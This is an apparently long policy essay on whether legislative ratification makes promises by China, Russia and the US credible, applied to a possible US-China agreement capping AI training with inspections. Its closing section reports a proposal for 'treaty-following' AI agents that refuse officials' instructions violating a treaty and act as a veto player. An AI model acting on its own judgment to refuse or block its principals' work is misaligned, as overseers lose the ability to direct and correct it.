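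Even a favorable vote would leave Ukraine dependent on the executive branch. Curran reports that lawmakers have criticized the administration for not delivering financial aid that Congress had authorized. Zelensky is seeking more than a vote, and said on November 30 that he had discussed specific provisions with the commander of American forces in Europe and that negotiators were linking the guarantees to a funded plan for rebuilding Ukraine.

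## Law and ratification in a party-state

Ukraine and Saudi Arabia wanted a vote in Congress partly because American legislators can refuse. China also requires its legislature to approve important treaties, and it often writes policies and international promises into domestic law, a practice called codification. But the Communist Party controls the legislators who vote, the judges who apply the law and the ministries that carry it out. China's partners therefore have to judge whether a vote or a statute makes a promise any more credible than the word of the Party's leaders alone.

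### How China approves a treaty

China's constitution divides the treaty power among three institutions, in provisions that the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012) reproduces. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president ratifies those it approves. The full NPC has nearly 3,000 delegates but meets for only about ten days a year, so the Standing Committee, with about 175 members, handles most legislation.

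The NPC Standing Committee's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) lists the agreements that need the committee's approval. They include peace treaties and other political treaties, agreements on borders or extradition, and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The committee must also vote when the parties agree that a treaty requires ratification, so a foreign government can secure a vote by negotiating a ratification clause. The State Council approves many lesser agreements. The rest only have to be filed with the State Council or registered with the Foreign Ministry.

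The list does not mention arms control, but the committee votes on arms control treaties too. In 2020 it agreed to join the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons and which Donald Trump had vowed to leave, Wendy Wu reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

Article 19 of the 1990 law requires China to follow much the same procedure to withdraw from a treaty as it used to join. On paper, this rule is stricter than America's, and it is close to the "mirror principle" that Harold Koh has urged on the United States without success.

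Neither the committee's five-year plan, which NPC Observer (2023) translated, nor its legislative plan for 2026 lists a revision of the 1990 law. The State Council did add detailed regulations, in force since January 2023, which name ten types of treaty that need the committee's vote. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), before officials conclude a treaty that involves vital national interests, they must report it to the Party's Central Committee. The Party leadership therefore decides on such treaties before the legislature does.

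*The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) makes the order of authority explicit. Article 5 puts foreign relations under the "centralized and overall leadership" of the Party, and article 10 then confirms the legislature's power to ratify and denounce treaties.

The NPC Standing Committee has apparently never voted down a treaty. NPC Observer's *FAQs* counts one bill in the committee's history (an amendment to the Highway Law) that failed to win a majority, and four others that the committee shelved. Members sometimes force changes to drafts, as they did with a 2016 law on foreign nongovernmental organizations. But under Xi Jinping the Party has repeatedly told the committee to seek instructions on major issues, and recent votes on politically important bills have tended to be unanimous.

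Treaties still sometimes wait years for ratification. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its diplomats have said since about 2000 that the treaty is before the NPC. Few foreigners believe legislators are holding it up against the leadership's wishes. As Putnam pointed out, a government that controls its legislature can't convincingly blame it. China is more likely waiting for the United States to ratify first.

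When the leadership wants a treaty, approval is quick and nearly certain. China signed the convention creating the International Organization for Mediation on May 30, 2025, and the committee decided to ratify it about a month later, at its next regular meeting (IOMed 2025). A partner that has reached a deal with China's leaders has little reason to fear that the deal will fail for lack of votes.

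| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an important treaty? | Two-thirds of the Senate | A majority of the NPC Standing Committee | Both houses of parliament, by law |
| Who decides to leave it? | In practice, the president | The NPC Standing Committee | Both houses of parliament, by law |
| Have legislators blocked a treaty that the leader wanted? | Often | No known case | In the 1990s, but not recently |

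### Why the law might add nothing

Skeptics argue that a law restrains a leader only if some person or institution can use it to stop him. In China, they say, neither legislators nor judges can do this. Legislators are unlikely to depart from the Party leadership's decisions, and judges work under the Party's authority and have no power to strike down a national law. The leadership can therefore amend, reinterpret or ignore any law that gets in its way, so on this view a promise written into law is no more believable than the same promise made in a speech.

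Martin's signaling model leads to a similar conclusion. Xi gives up almost nothing to win a vote in the NPC Standing Committee, so *z*, which in her model is what a leader must give up to join, is close to zero and the vote reveals very little about his intentions.

The two middle steps of the skeptical argument are hard to dispute. The first step is more doubtful, because a law may affect what a government does even if nobody can use it to veto the government's decisions. Scholars have suggested four ways this could happen.

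### Instructions to officials

Leaders in Beijing cannot watch every province and factory. Zhang and Ginsburg, in *China's Turn Toward Law*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a superior depends on subordinates who have their own interests and know more about local conditions. They argue that because Xi has turned away from provincial autonomy, he has to rely on courts and written rules to control local officials.

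Codification also gives officials and judges a domestic law to apply. Most treaty obligations take effect inside China only through national legislation (Brookings 2020). According to China Justice Observer, a legal website, neither the NPC nor the Supreme People's Court has clearly settled how judges should apply treaties directly. An official who wants to close an illegal factory has a stronger legal basis in a Chinese statute than in a treaty.

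China's record on the ozone layer shows why a foreign government might care. Under the Montreal Protocol, China had to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, by 2010. Outside scientists found that global emissions of the gas had started rising after 2012. They used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers were using the gas to make insulating foam. Beijing sent inspectors and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. There is little sign that China's leaders had wanted the breach, but they had failed to control the companies that profited from it.

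A detailed statute that names a responsible ministry, sets penalties and funds inspectors can therefore be good evidence that the leadership wants its officials to keep the promise. But it is poor evidence of what will happen if the top leader changes his mind, because the same officials would then carry out the new policy. Other party-states also treat treaty law largely as a matter of administration. In August 2026 Vietnamese legislators examined a revision of their law on international agreements that would let more institutions sign such agreements and simplify the procedures, according to VNA's *NA Standing Committee examines draft revised law on international agreements* (2026).

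### Publicity

Repealing a published law attracts more attention than dropping a secret instruction. The 1990 law requires the NPC Standing Committee to publish in its official bulletin the treaties it approves. Foreign companies and Chinese citizens can then see what the government promised, and a reversal may frighten investors or embarrass the leaders who announced the policy.

Chinese leaders can often abandon a promise without repealing anything. Article 30 of the Foreign Relations Law commits China to carry out its treaties in good faith, but under article 31 doing so must not undermine "the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests." The leadership decides what these interests require. The Vienna Convention rules out such excuses, but a foreign government could not expect a Chinese judge to enforce the convention against the Party.

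### Promises among the elite

An autocrat also needs to make believable promises to supporters at home. The economist Roger Myerson argued in 2008 that a ruler with unlimited power has trouble attracting supporters, because they know he can refuse to reward them once he has won. Suppose a ruler owes rewards to ten commanders. If each commander knows only what he received, the ruler can cheat one and lose only that one. If all ten meet regularly at court, cheating one alarms the other nine, and the ruler may lose them all. Creating such a council therefore limits the ruler's freedom in a way that lets his followers trust him.

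Carles Boix and Milan Svolik extended this idea in 2013. In their theory, parties and legislatures help a dictator's allies learn what he is doing, so honest setbacks are less likely to look like betrayal and provoke a rebellion. But these institutions restrain the dictator only while his allies are strong enough to threaten him. Once he has enough power, parties and legislatures may continue to meet without constraining him.

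Foreign governments have no seat on the council Myerson describes, so they gain from it only if powerful insiders want the agreement kept, perhaps because their provinces or companies profit from it. The balance of power that Boix and Svolik consider necessary also seems to have weakened in China. Xi filled the Party's top committee with allies in 2022, and in October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two highest-ranking generals under Xi. An institution that once forced Chinese leaders to bargain with one another may now restrain Xi much less.

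### Audiences at home

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats face an elite that can punish them for backing down from a threat, and can remove them if its members coordinate. She found that threats by single-party regimes were about as effective as threats by democracies. Threats by personalist dictators, who control the security services that watch everyone else, were less effective. Mattes and Rodríguez found that single-party autocracies also cooperated more than personalist ones. Given these results, it matters whether China is still ruled mainly by a party or increasingly by one man.

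Ordinary citizens can be an audience too. In a 2013 study of nationalist protests in China, Jessica Chen Weiss argued that permitting a protest is a costly signal because a crowd that starts by denouncing foreigners may turn on the government. China allowed large demonstrations after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, China prevented protests, and this helped convince American officials that Beijing wanted to settle the dispute.

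Weiss's mechanism adds more credibility to Chinese threats than to Chinese promises of restraint. Nationalists may be furious if the government makes a concession to the United States, but they are unlikely to protest if it later withdraws the concession. Suppressing a protest shows that the leadership values cooperation at the time, but it doesn't create anyone who will object if the leadership loses interest.

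### The laws China rewrote for the WTO

China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001 is the best evidence for codification. By the government's count, central authorities reviewed more than 2,300 laws, regulations and departmental rules to bring them into line with WTO commitments, and local authorities reviewed about 190,000. The average tariff fell from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent in 2010. The scale of the legal review makes it unlikely that the leadership planned to ignore the agreement.

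China's later record depends heavily on the kind of promise. It generally carried out its tariff cuts, which were published numbers that any importer could check. When it lost a WTO dispute, it usually changed the measure in question. In 2014, WTO judges ruled against its export quotas on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China abolished the quotas within about five months.

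China kept its promises less reliably when they depended on officials' discretion, and in these cases the text of the law was a poor guide to what a foreign company would encounter. A WTO panel ruled in 2012 that China was unlawfully keeping foreign companies out of its market for processing card payments. China issued new rules, but American Express did not win approval to process local payments until 2020, and Mastercard did not begin until 2024. China also did not report any local government subsidies to the WTO until 2016. When relations with Australia worsened in 2020, Chinese buyers stopped importing Australian coal, although the government never published a ban.

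In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry into the WTO on the terms agreed. The US government was in a trade dispute with China at the time. In 2020 a WTO panel found that the United States had itself broken the rules with Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, but it kept the tariffs in place.

The successes may also owe less to Chinese law than to the WTO, which can allow members to retaliate against a country that ignores a ruling. Reformers in Beijing also wanted the changes China had promised, because they hoped that WTO rules would help them overcome resistance from state-owned companies. The leadership later found another legal way to control rare earths. In April 2025, during a new tariff fight with the United States, it cited national security and required exporters of seven rare earths to obtain licenses.

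### Hong Kong

China's promise to Hong Kong had more law behind it than most international promises. In the 1984 Joint Declaration, a ratified treaty with Britain, China undertook to give the territory a high degree of autonomy and to leave its social and economic systems unchanged for 50 years after the handover in 1997. The treaty also required China to write these policies into a national statute. China's legislature, the NPC, did so in detail in 1990, when it adopted the Basic Law, which serves as Hong Kong's constitution.

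The Basic Law left Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. The city's government tried in 2003 but withdrew its bill after about half a million people protested. In 2019 larger protests began over a proposal to allow extradition to mainland China.

On May 28, 2020, the NPC voted 2,878 to 1 to have its Standing Committee write a security law for Hong Kong. The committee passed the law unanimously on June 30. Hong Kong residents first saw the full text late that night, as it took effect. The law carries sentences of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and it overrides any local law that conflicts with it.

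Beijing added the national security law to an annex of the Basic Law that lists the national laws applying in Hong Kong, so it did not have to repeal the Basic Law itself. It argued that national security had always been a matter for the central government. The Basic Law limits the annex to defense, foreign affairs and other matters outside the city's autonomy, and critics replied that it had reserved national security legislation for Hong Kong's own legislature. But the NPC Standing Committee has the final power to interpret the Basic Law, and in 2021 Hong Kong's highest court held that it could not review whether the security law was consistent with the Basic Law.

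Britain called the law a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration. China rejects this, and its Foreign Ministry had already called the declaration a historical document with no practical force in 2017. The treaty has no procedure for settling disputes, so Britain's main practical response was to offer many Hong Kong residents a path to British citizenship.

The case strongly supports the skeptics. Codification made the promise more detailed but gave no one the means to hold Beijing to it, and Beijing's power to interpret the statute made it easier to change course while claiming to obey the law. Still, China kept much of the bargain for over twenty years, and Hong Kong retains its own currency, customs territory and commercial courts, which are useful to the mainland. Business interests may still have some influence. In August 2021 the NPC Standing Committee put off a vote on extending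 China's law against foreign sanctions to Hong Kong, where banks feared that it would conflict with American sanctions. Caixin's *China's Top Legislature Postpones Vote to Apply Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021) quotes the city's delegate as saying the committee would "continue to study related issues."

### The end of presidential term limits

From 1982, China's constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. The Party published a proposal to remove the limit in late February 2018, and the NPC adopted it two weeks later. An amendment requires the votes of two-thirds of all delegates. This one passed with 2,958 votes in favor, two against and three abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018).

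Zhang and Ginsburg argue that Xi would hardly have accepted the political damage of amending the constitution to remove the presidential term limit unless the Party's leaders believed that the constitution gave power legitimacy. He could have governed through his posts as head of the Party and the military, neither of which had a formal term limit. Many observers instead concluded that Chinese law had failed to restrain Xi on the point that mattered most to him.

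The episode fits Zhang and Ginsburg's broader argument against scholars such as Carl Minzner, who wrote in 2011 that China was turning against law. Zhang and Ginsburg point out that under Xi the courts have gained more independence from local governments and more authority over disputes between citizens and officials. The 2018 amendments also created a National Supervision Commission, a state institution regulated by law, and placed under it anti-corruption investigations that the Party had run by itself. They think law can strengthen a dictatorship as well as limit it, and they do not claim that these changes make China less authoritarian. But they also think relying on law may gradually constrain the Party.

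Both readings can be right, but the distinction matters to a foreign partner. A leader who changes a law before doing what it prohibits gives others some warning, which in this case lasted two weeks. The legal requirement affected how Xi extended his tenure, but there is no sign that it made him less likely to extend it.

### Russia's two parliaments

Russia is a useful comparison because its constitution has changed less since the 1990s than its parliament has. Under Russian law, ending a treaty that parliament approved by statute generally requires another statute. In the 1990s, legislators could block a treaty the president wanted. Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, but Communists and nationalists in the Duma, the lower house, held it up for the rest of his presidency. The Duma approved it only in April 2000, by 288 votes to 131, with conditions that tied it to the survival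 of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia would suspend its participation in New START. Both houses passed a law to that effect the next day, leaving the decision to resume participation to the president. The Duma had ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 with 74 votes against. In early October 2023, Putin suggested that Russia could revoke that ratification. The Duma approved the revocation by 415 votes to none on October 18, the upper house followed by 156 to none, and Putin signed it on November 2.

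The revocation put Russia in the same legal position as the United States, and Russia said it would not test unless the United States did, so the practical effect may be small. But the votes show that requiring legislators to approve a withdrawal does little to constrain a leader when they aren't independent. In 2023 the requirement delayed Putin by a day in one case and a few weeks in the other.

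### Signing without meaning to comply

Signaling theories usually assume that a government ratifies a treaty to show that it will comply. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2011) describes a case in which ratification may signal the opposite. Many dictatorships that practice torture have joined the convention, and in the paper's model the ones that torture most are the most likely to join.

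They explain the dictator's decision to join as a signal to his opponents at home. The convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite torturers they find on their territory, so it is dangerous for a dictator who loses power. In 1998 the British police arrested Chile's former ruler, Augusto Pinochet, and Britain's highest court relied on the convention in holding that he could be extradited. A dictator who joins and goes on torturing shows his opponents that he does not expect to lose power and will do whatever is necessary to keep it.

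Suppose a former dictator would lose 10 points if prosecuted. A ruthless dictator, who would use any amount of violence to survive, has a 10 percent chance of losing power, so he loses 1 point on average by joining. A milder one has a 60 percent chance, so he loses 6. If joining also frightens the opposition, and that is worth 3 points to either of them, only the ruthless dictator joins. Joining separates the two types as clearly as in Martin's model, but here the dictator who joins will break the treaty.

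The theory also implies that dictators who sign should face less opposition and last longer in office. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, contrasts the theory with James Vreeland's argument that autocracies with several political parties are under more pressure to sign and also face more dissent, which gives them more reason to torture. If Vreeland is right, the dictator isn't sending a signal by signing. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, argue that courts may influence decisions both to ratify and to comply, so researchers should study the two together.

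Neither account transfers easily to arms control or trade. A dictator can intimidate his opponents by torturing them in defiance of a treaty, but he would gain little at home from secretly exceeding a limit on missiles. A partner in these areas still needs to ask whom a ratification is meant to impress. China approved two conventions against forced labor in April 2022, shortly before a visit by the United Nations human rights chief, the South China Morning Post reported in *China ratifies forced labour conventions ahead of visit by UN rights chief*. At the time, China faced allegations of forced labor in Xinjiang, which it denies. The timing suggests that foreign opinion was at least part of the reason for the ratification.

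### One leader for many years

A leader who never faces an election might seem a better partner than a president who leaves after four or eight years. Xi has led China since 2012 and has dealt with Barack Obama, Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again. In that period the United States joined or left the Paris Agreement four times, while China has been a member since 2016.

Party rule can also preserve a promise across changes of leader. China pledged in 1964 that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has repeated the pledge, although no treaty or legislative vote requires it. Outsiders can't know whether China would keep the pledge in a losing war. But the policy has lasted six decades, which suggests that a party can be consistent without a legal requirement when it still believes in what it promised.

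But long tenure only makes a change of leader less likely, and the same leader can still change his mind. Suppose a leader has a 3 percent chance of leaving office each year, and any successor would drop the agreement. The agreement then has about a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years. If the leader also has a 5 percent chance each year of changing his mind, and nobody can stop him from withdrawing, the chance falls to about 44 percent. Independent legislators and courts are valuable to a partner largely because they can make it harder for a leader to act on such a change of mind.

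Xi has changed course abruptly before. In December 2022 China abandoned most of its strict Covid controls within weeks, although he had defended them at the Party congress in October. Standing beside Obama in September 2015, he said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. American officials reported in 2018 that China had installed missiles there. China says its facilities are defensive and within its rights. Xi was in office throughout, but his continuity did not secure what the United States thought he had promised.

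Succession is a greater risk in a system built around one person. The alliance study by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel suggests that partners should worry most about a successor with different supporters. Xi is 73 and has not publicly designated a successor. The next Party congress, due in 2027, may reveal one, but the Party could also give Xi another term and leave China's partners uncertain about the succession for five more years.

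## Which legal form would lend weight to an AI agreement

The United States and China have started making promises to each other about artificial intelligence, and neither country's legislature has voted on any of them. So far the promises are too modest for a vote to add much. But if the two governments ever agreed to limit the AI they build, each would be trusting the other with its security, and the agreement's legal form would matter much more.

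### Promises without signatures

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Each published its own text, and neither has published a document that both signed. The American text, in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording.

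The texts left most details for later. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had defined which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Meanwhile, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) had reported a week after the visit that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

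Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he made the narrower statement that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

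An understanding like this gives a partner very little to rely on. If an American drone swarm attacked a radar station with almost no human supervision, Washington could say the operation was not a major one. Beijing could say it had never promised anything about radar stations. The reporting rules Congress passed in 2022 apparently do not cover oral pledges, so legislators may never receive a text.

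Other countries have produced signed documents, but these do not restrain the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is a treaty under international law. The United States has not ratified it, China has not signed it, and it does not cover national defense. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, back the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China joined.

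### Human control of nuclear weapons

One pledge about AI has already partly entered American law. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress included a related statement of policy in its annual defense act. Under that policy, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

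Codification strengthened the pledge a little, because a later president can't repeal that statement alone. But a statement of policy carries no penalty and cuts off no money. In 2023 members of both parties had proposed a stronger bill, which Congress did not pass, to bar federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A spending ban would have given legislators the same tool they used in the 1980s to keep Ronald Reagan's missile defense tests within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. China appears not to have published any equivalent law.

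The pledge was also easy to make, because few generals want software to start a nuclear war and the United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, so each has to rely on the other's good sense. That may be enough for this pledge, since a government that broke it would gain little, but it wouldn't be enough for a limit on the AI systems that both governments expect to decide their economic and military rivalry.

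### When a president needs Congress

American law restricts the forms that an arms limit can take. A provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), bars the executive branch from using that act or any other to obligate the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or new legislation. Richard Nixon complied in 1972 by asking both houses of Congress to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement.

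Whether the provision would apply to an AI agreement depends on two words, the first of which is "obligate". George H.W. Bush could withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991 without asking Congress because his pledge was nonbinding. Trump could likewise promise Xi almost anything about AI if both sides understood that the promise was only political.

The second word, "armaments", does not obviously cover a commercial model that writes software and answers customers' questions, but the same model may be able to find flaws in an enemy's computer networks or help plan an attack. An agreement that limited only private companies would probably fall outside the provision. One that also limited the Defense Department's training of AI models would be much closer to a traditional arms limit. Executive branch lawyers tend to read such restrictions narrowly, and anyone who sued would face the usual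 difficulty in showing standing.

A president who got past section 2573(b) would still need legal authority over the companies. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interests of national defense. Critics thought even a reporting rule stretched the law, and forbidding a company to train a model would stretch it much further. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

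### A cap on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing power that any company or agency on their territory can use to train a model, and to admit each other's inspectors to their large data centers. The two governments could make this promise in several forms.

| Form | Speed | Price as a signal | Who can end it | Power over companies | After a change of leader |
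|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Article II treaty | Months to years | High | In practice the president, unless the Senate or Congress has set limits | Needs a separate law | Binds until the successor gives notice and the notice period ends |
| US congressional-executive agreement | Months to years | Fairly high, if Congress votes after the talks | Probably the president, but only Congress can repeal the law | Yes, in the same law | The law survives unless Congress tied it to the agreement |
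| US statute with no agreement | Months to years | Depends on how hard the president worked for it | Congress | Yes | Survives, though the successor may enforce it weakly |
| US sole executive agreement | Days to weeks | Low | The president | Only under existing laws | The successor can leave after any notice period |
| US nonbinding pledge | Days | Low | The president, at once | None | The successor can drop it |
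| Chinese treaty with a Standing Committee vote | Weeks to months | Low | The committee, on the Party leadership's decision | Yes, through laws and regulations | Depends on the Party's leaders |
| Chinese statute | Months to years | Low, though a detailed text is informative | The legislature, on the Party leadership's decision | Yes | Depends on the Party's leaders, but repeal is public |
| Chinese nonbinding pledge | Days | Low | The Party leadership | Yes, through official instructions | Depends on the Party's leaders |

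The countries differ most in the column on companies. The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from training a model whatever form the international promise takes, while the US government would need a statute or have to rely on a voluntary accord that the companies could abandon. China would therefore have a practical reason to ask for a vote in Congress, apart from anything the vote might reveal about the president.

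The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for an AI agreement because it too required inspections of private businesses. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A partner country that looked only at the Senate's vote would have missed both the three-year delay and this loophole. AI companies would have stronger reasons than most chemical companies to resist foreign inspectors, since their most valuable property is information that an inspector might copy.

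The table shows a second mismatch, in how hard it is for each leader to secure ratification. Beijing would learn something from a president's struggle for Senate votes, but Washington would learn almost nothing from a vote by Xi's committee, because he could get one at its next meeting.

American senators would probably also demand something in return for their votes, as Sam Nunn did for SALT II. One obvious demand would be tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was pressing Trump for them in the same week that 17 of his fellow Democrats asked for an AI agreement with Beijing. Moscow never seemed to mind the American weapons that presidents bought to win votes for arms treaties. China would mind losing the chips, and a concession that won over the Senate might lead China to reject the agreement.

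China would have to show its intentions in some other way, and the most promising is to admit inspectors. Opening a data center to foreigners exposes secrets, and a government that planned to cheat would have more to lose from doing so. Lisa Martin and Page Fortna made much the same argument about governments that let in peacekeepers after a civil war.

### A larger temptation

Martin's model shows why it is harder to make a credible agreement on AI than on most subjects. In the earlier example, cheating was worth 10 minus a penalty and cooperation was worth 6 to a reliable government, so it complied if the penalty was above 4. Now suppose that a secret lead in AI raises the gain from cheating to 14. Even a reliable government then complies only if the penalty is above 8. With the old penalty of 5, cheating is worth 9, so both the reliable and the unreliable government cheat.

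A hard-won Senate vote can't fix this. The effort is already spent when a government decides whether to cheat, so the gain from cheating stays at 9. Nor can the vote distinguish reliable governments from unreliable ones when both would break the promise. If the penalty rises to 9, cheating is worth 5 again and the signal works as it did before, within the same narrow range. The penalty would have to exceed 12 to hold an unreliable government to the cap.

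The cheated partner's losses would probably grow as well. If the partner loses 24 instead of 6 when cheated, and still gains 4 from cooperation, it should cooperate only when it is at least 86 percent sure (24/28) that the other side will too. The threshold in the original example was 60 percent.

These figures assume that cheating is always detected. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 16 instead of 8. If they caught four in five, it would have to exceed 10. With better inspections, a much smaller penalty can therefore be enough. This matters because the usual punishment in an arms race, in which the victim builds the same weapon, may fail with AI. If a few months' lead turned out to be decisive, the victim's response would come too late to deter cheating. Nobody knows whether a lead would be decisive, and much of the disagreement about AI treaties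 is over this question.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The Moscow Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal would cover only about half of that time, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's six months would roughly match it.

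Suppose a country needs nine months after hearing that the cap is ending to reassemble the staff and chips for a large training run, while its rival is ready to start on the day the agreement ends. With six months' notice, the rival gets a three-month head start. With twelve months' notice, it gets none. But if the rival had already done four months of forbidden work in secret, its lead would be seven months with six months' notice and four months with twelve. A long notice period therefore guards against a lawful exit, but not against a government that cheats before giving notice or never gives it.

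### The case for a treaty

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* explains the draft's fifteen articles. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, so the draft would ban companies from repeating much of what they have already done. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

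Such an agreement could hardly work as a pledge, because it needs inspectors with a legal right of entry and is meant to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Each country would have to pass any laws needed to punish violators and create or empower an agency to police research. In the United States, the draft would require either a treaty with a separate statute or a congressional-executive agreement.

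The draft's provisions on leaving are tougher than those of any arms treaty discussed so far. A country must give twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and it must cooperate with them. This would solve the head-start problem if governments obeyed it. But a government usually leaves an arms treaty because it feels threatened, and such a government would be unlikely to surrender its best chips. The clause comes close to a ban on leaving, and senators would probably see it that way.

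The inspections are also weak because a surprise visit to a suspected site would need the unanimous approval of an executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers, having inspectors from both countries approve larger training runs on site, and banning the two countries from interfering with each other's spy satellites. A negotiator worried about cheating would still want to change the voting rule.

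Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. They propose working towards the agreement in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Governments would then set up secure channels between officials, followed by voluntary disclosures and joint tests of inspection methods, and finally a binding agreement. The September channel belongs to the second stage, although the two governments have not completed the first.

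### The case for signing nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for the opposite policy. It favors continued talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes any formal limit, warning that such limits hold back a country that honors them, to the advantage of one that doesn't.

Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship fleets of five powers. Japan pulled out in 1934 and built as it liked, after the others had spent a decade designing their navies around the treaty. The treaty worked a little better than this suggests, because Japan had to give two years' notice. The limits held until the end of 1936, and Japan laid down its first giant Yamato-class battleship only in November 1937, so Britain and the United States had time to respond. The case supports long notice periods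 at least as well as it supports refusing to sign.

The institute's second example is more troubling. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programs in history. The convention had no inspections, and the US Senate's unanimous approval in 1974 provided no evidence of what Soviet laboratories were doing.

The dispute is therefore about whether AI is more like battleships or biological weapons. The institute thinks it is like biological weapons, because it sees no equivalent of tonnage in AI and believes that an honest research program looks the same from outside as a dishonest one. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier models need thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of these, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, so inspectors can count chips much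 as they once counted missiles.

Scher and colleagues currently have the stronger argument about the size of training runs. They concede much of the institute's point about research, since a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new method unnoticed. They also expect better methods to let developers get more from the same computing power. A cap that inspectors can verify this year may limit little in five years unless the two governments keep lowering it.

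R Street also objects that the Treasury Department, which leads the talks for the United States, is the wrong body to set technical standards. China's choice of delegates has raised a similar problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that for a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two governments haven't yet matched their delegations, so they are still some way from agreeing on how to count chips.

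### Agents that refuse

A more unusual proposal is to build the commitment into the technology. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that states design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If ministries and armies came to depend on such agents, an official who wanted to violate the treaty would have trouble getting the work done. The agents would act as a kind of veto player that elections could not replace. The article calls this a self-executing commitment and adds that it might spare governments some of the intrusive monitoring an AI treaty would otherwise need.

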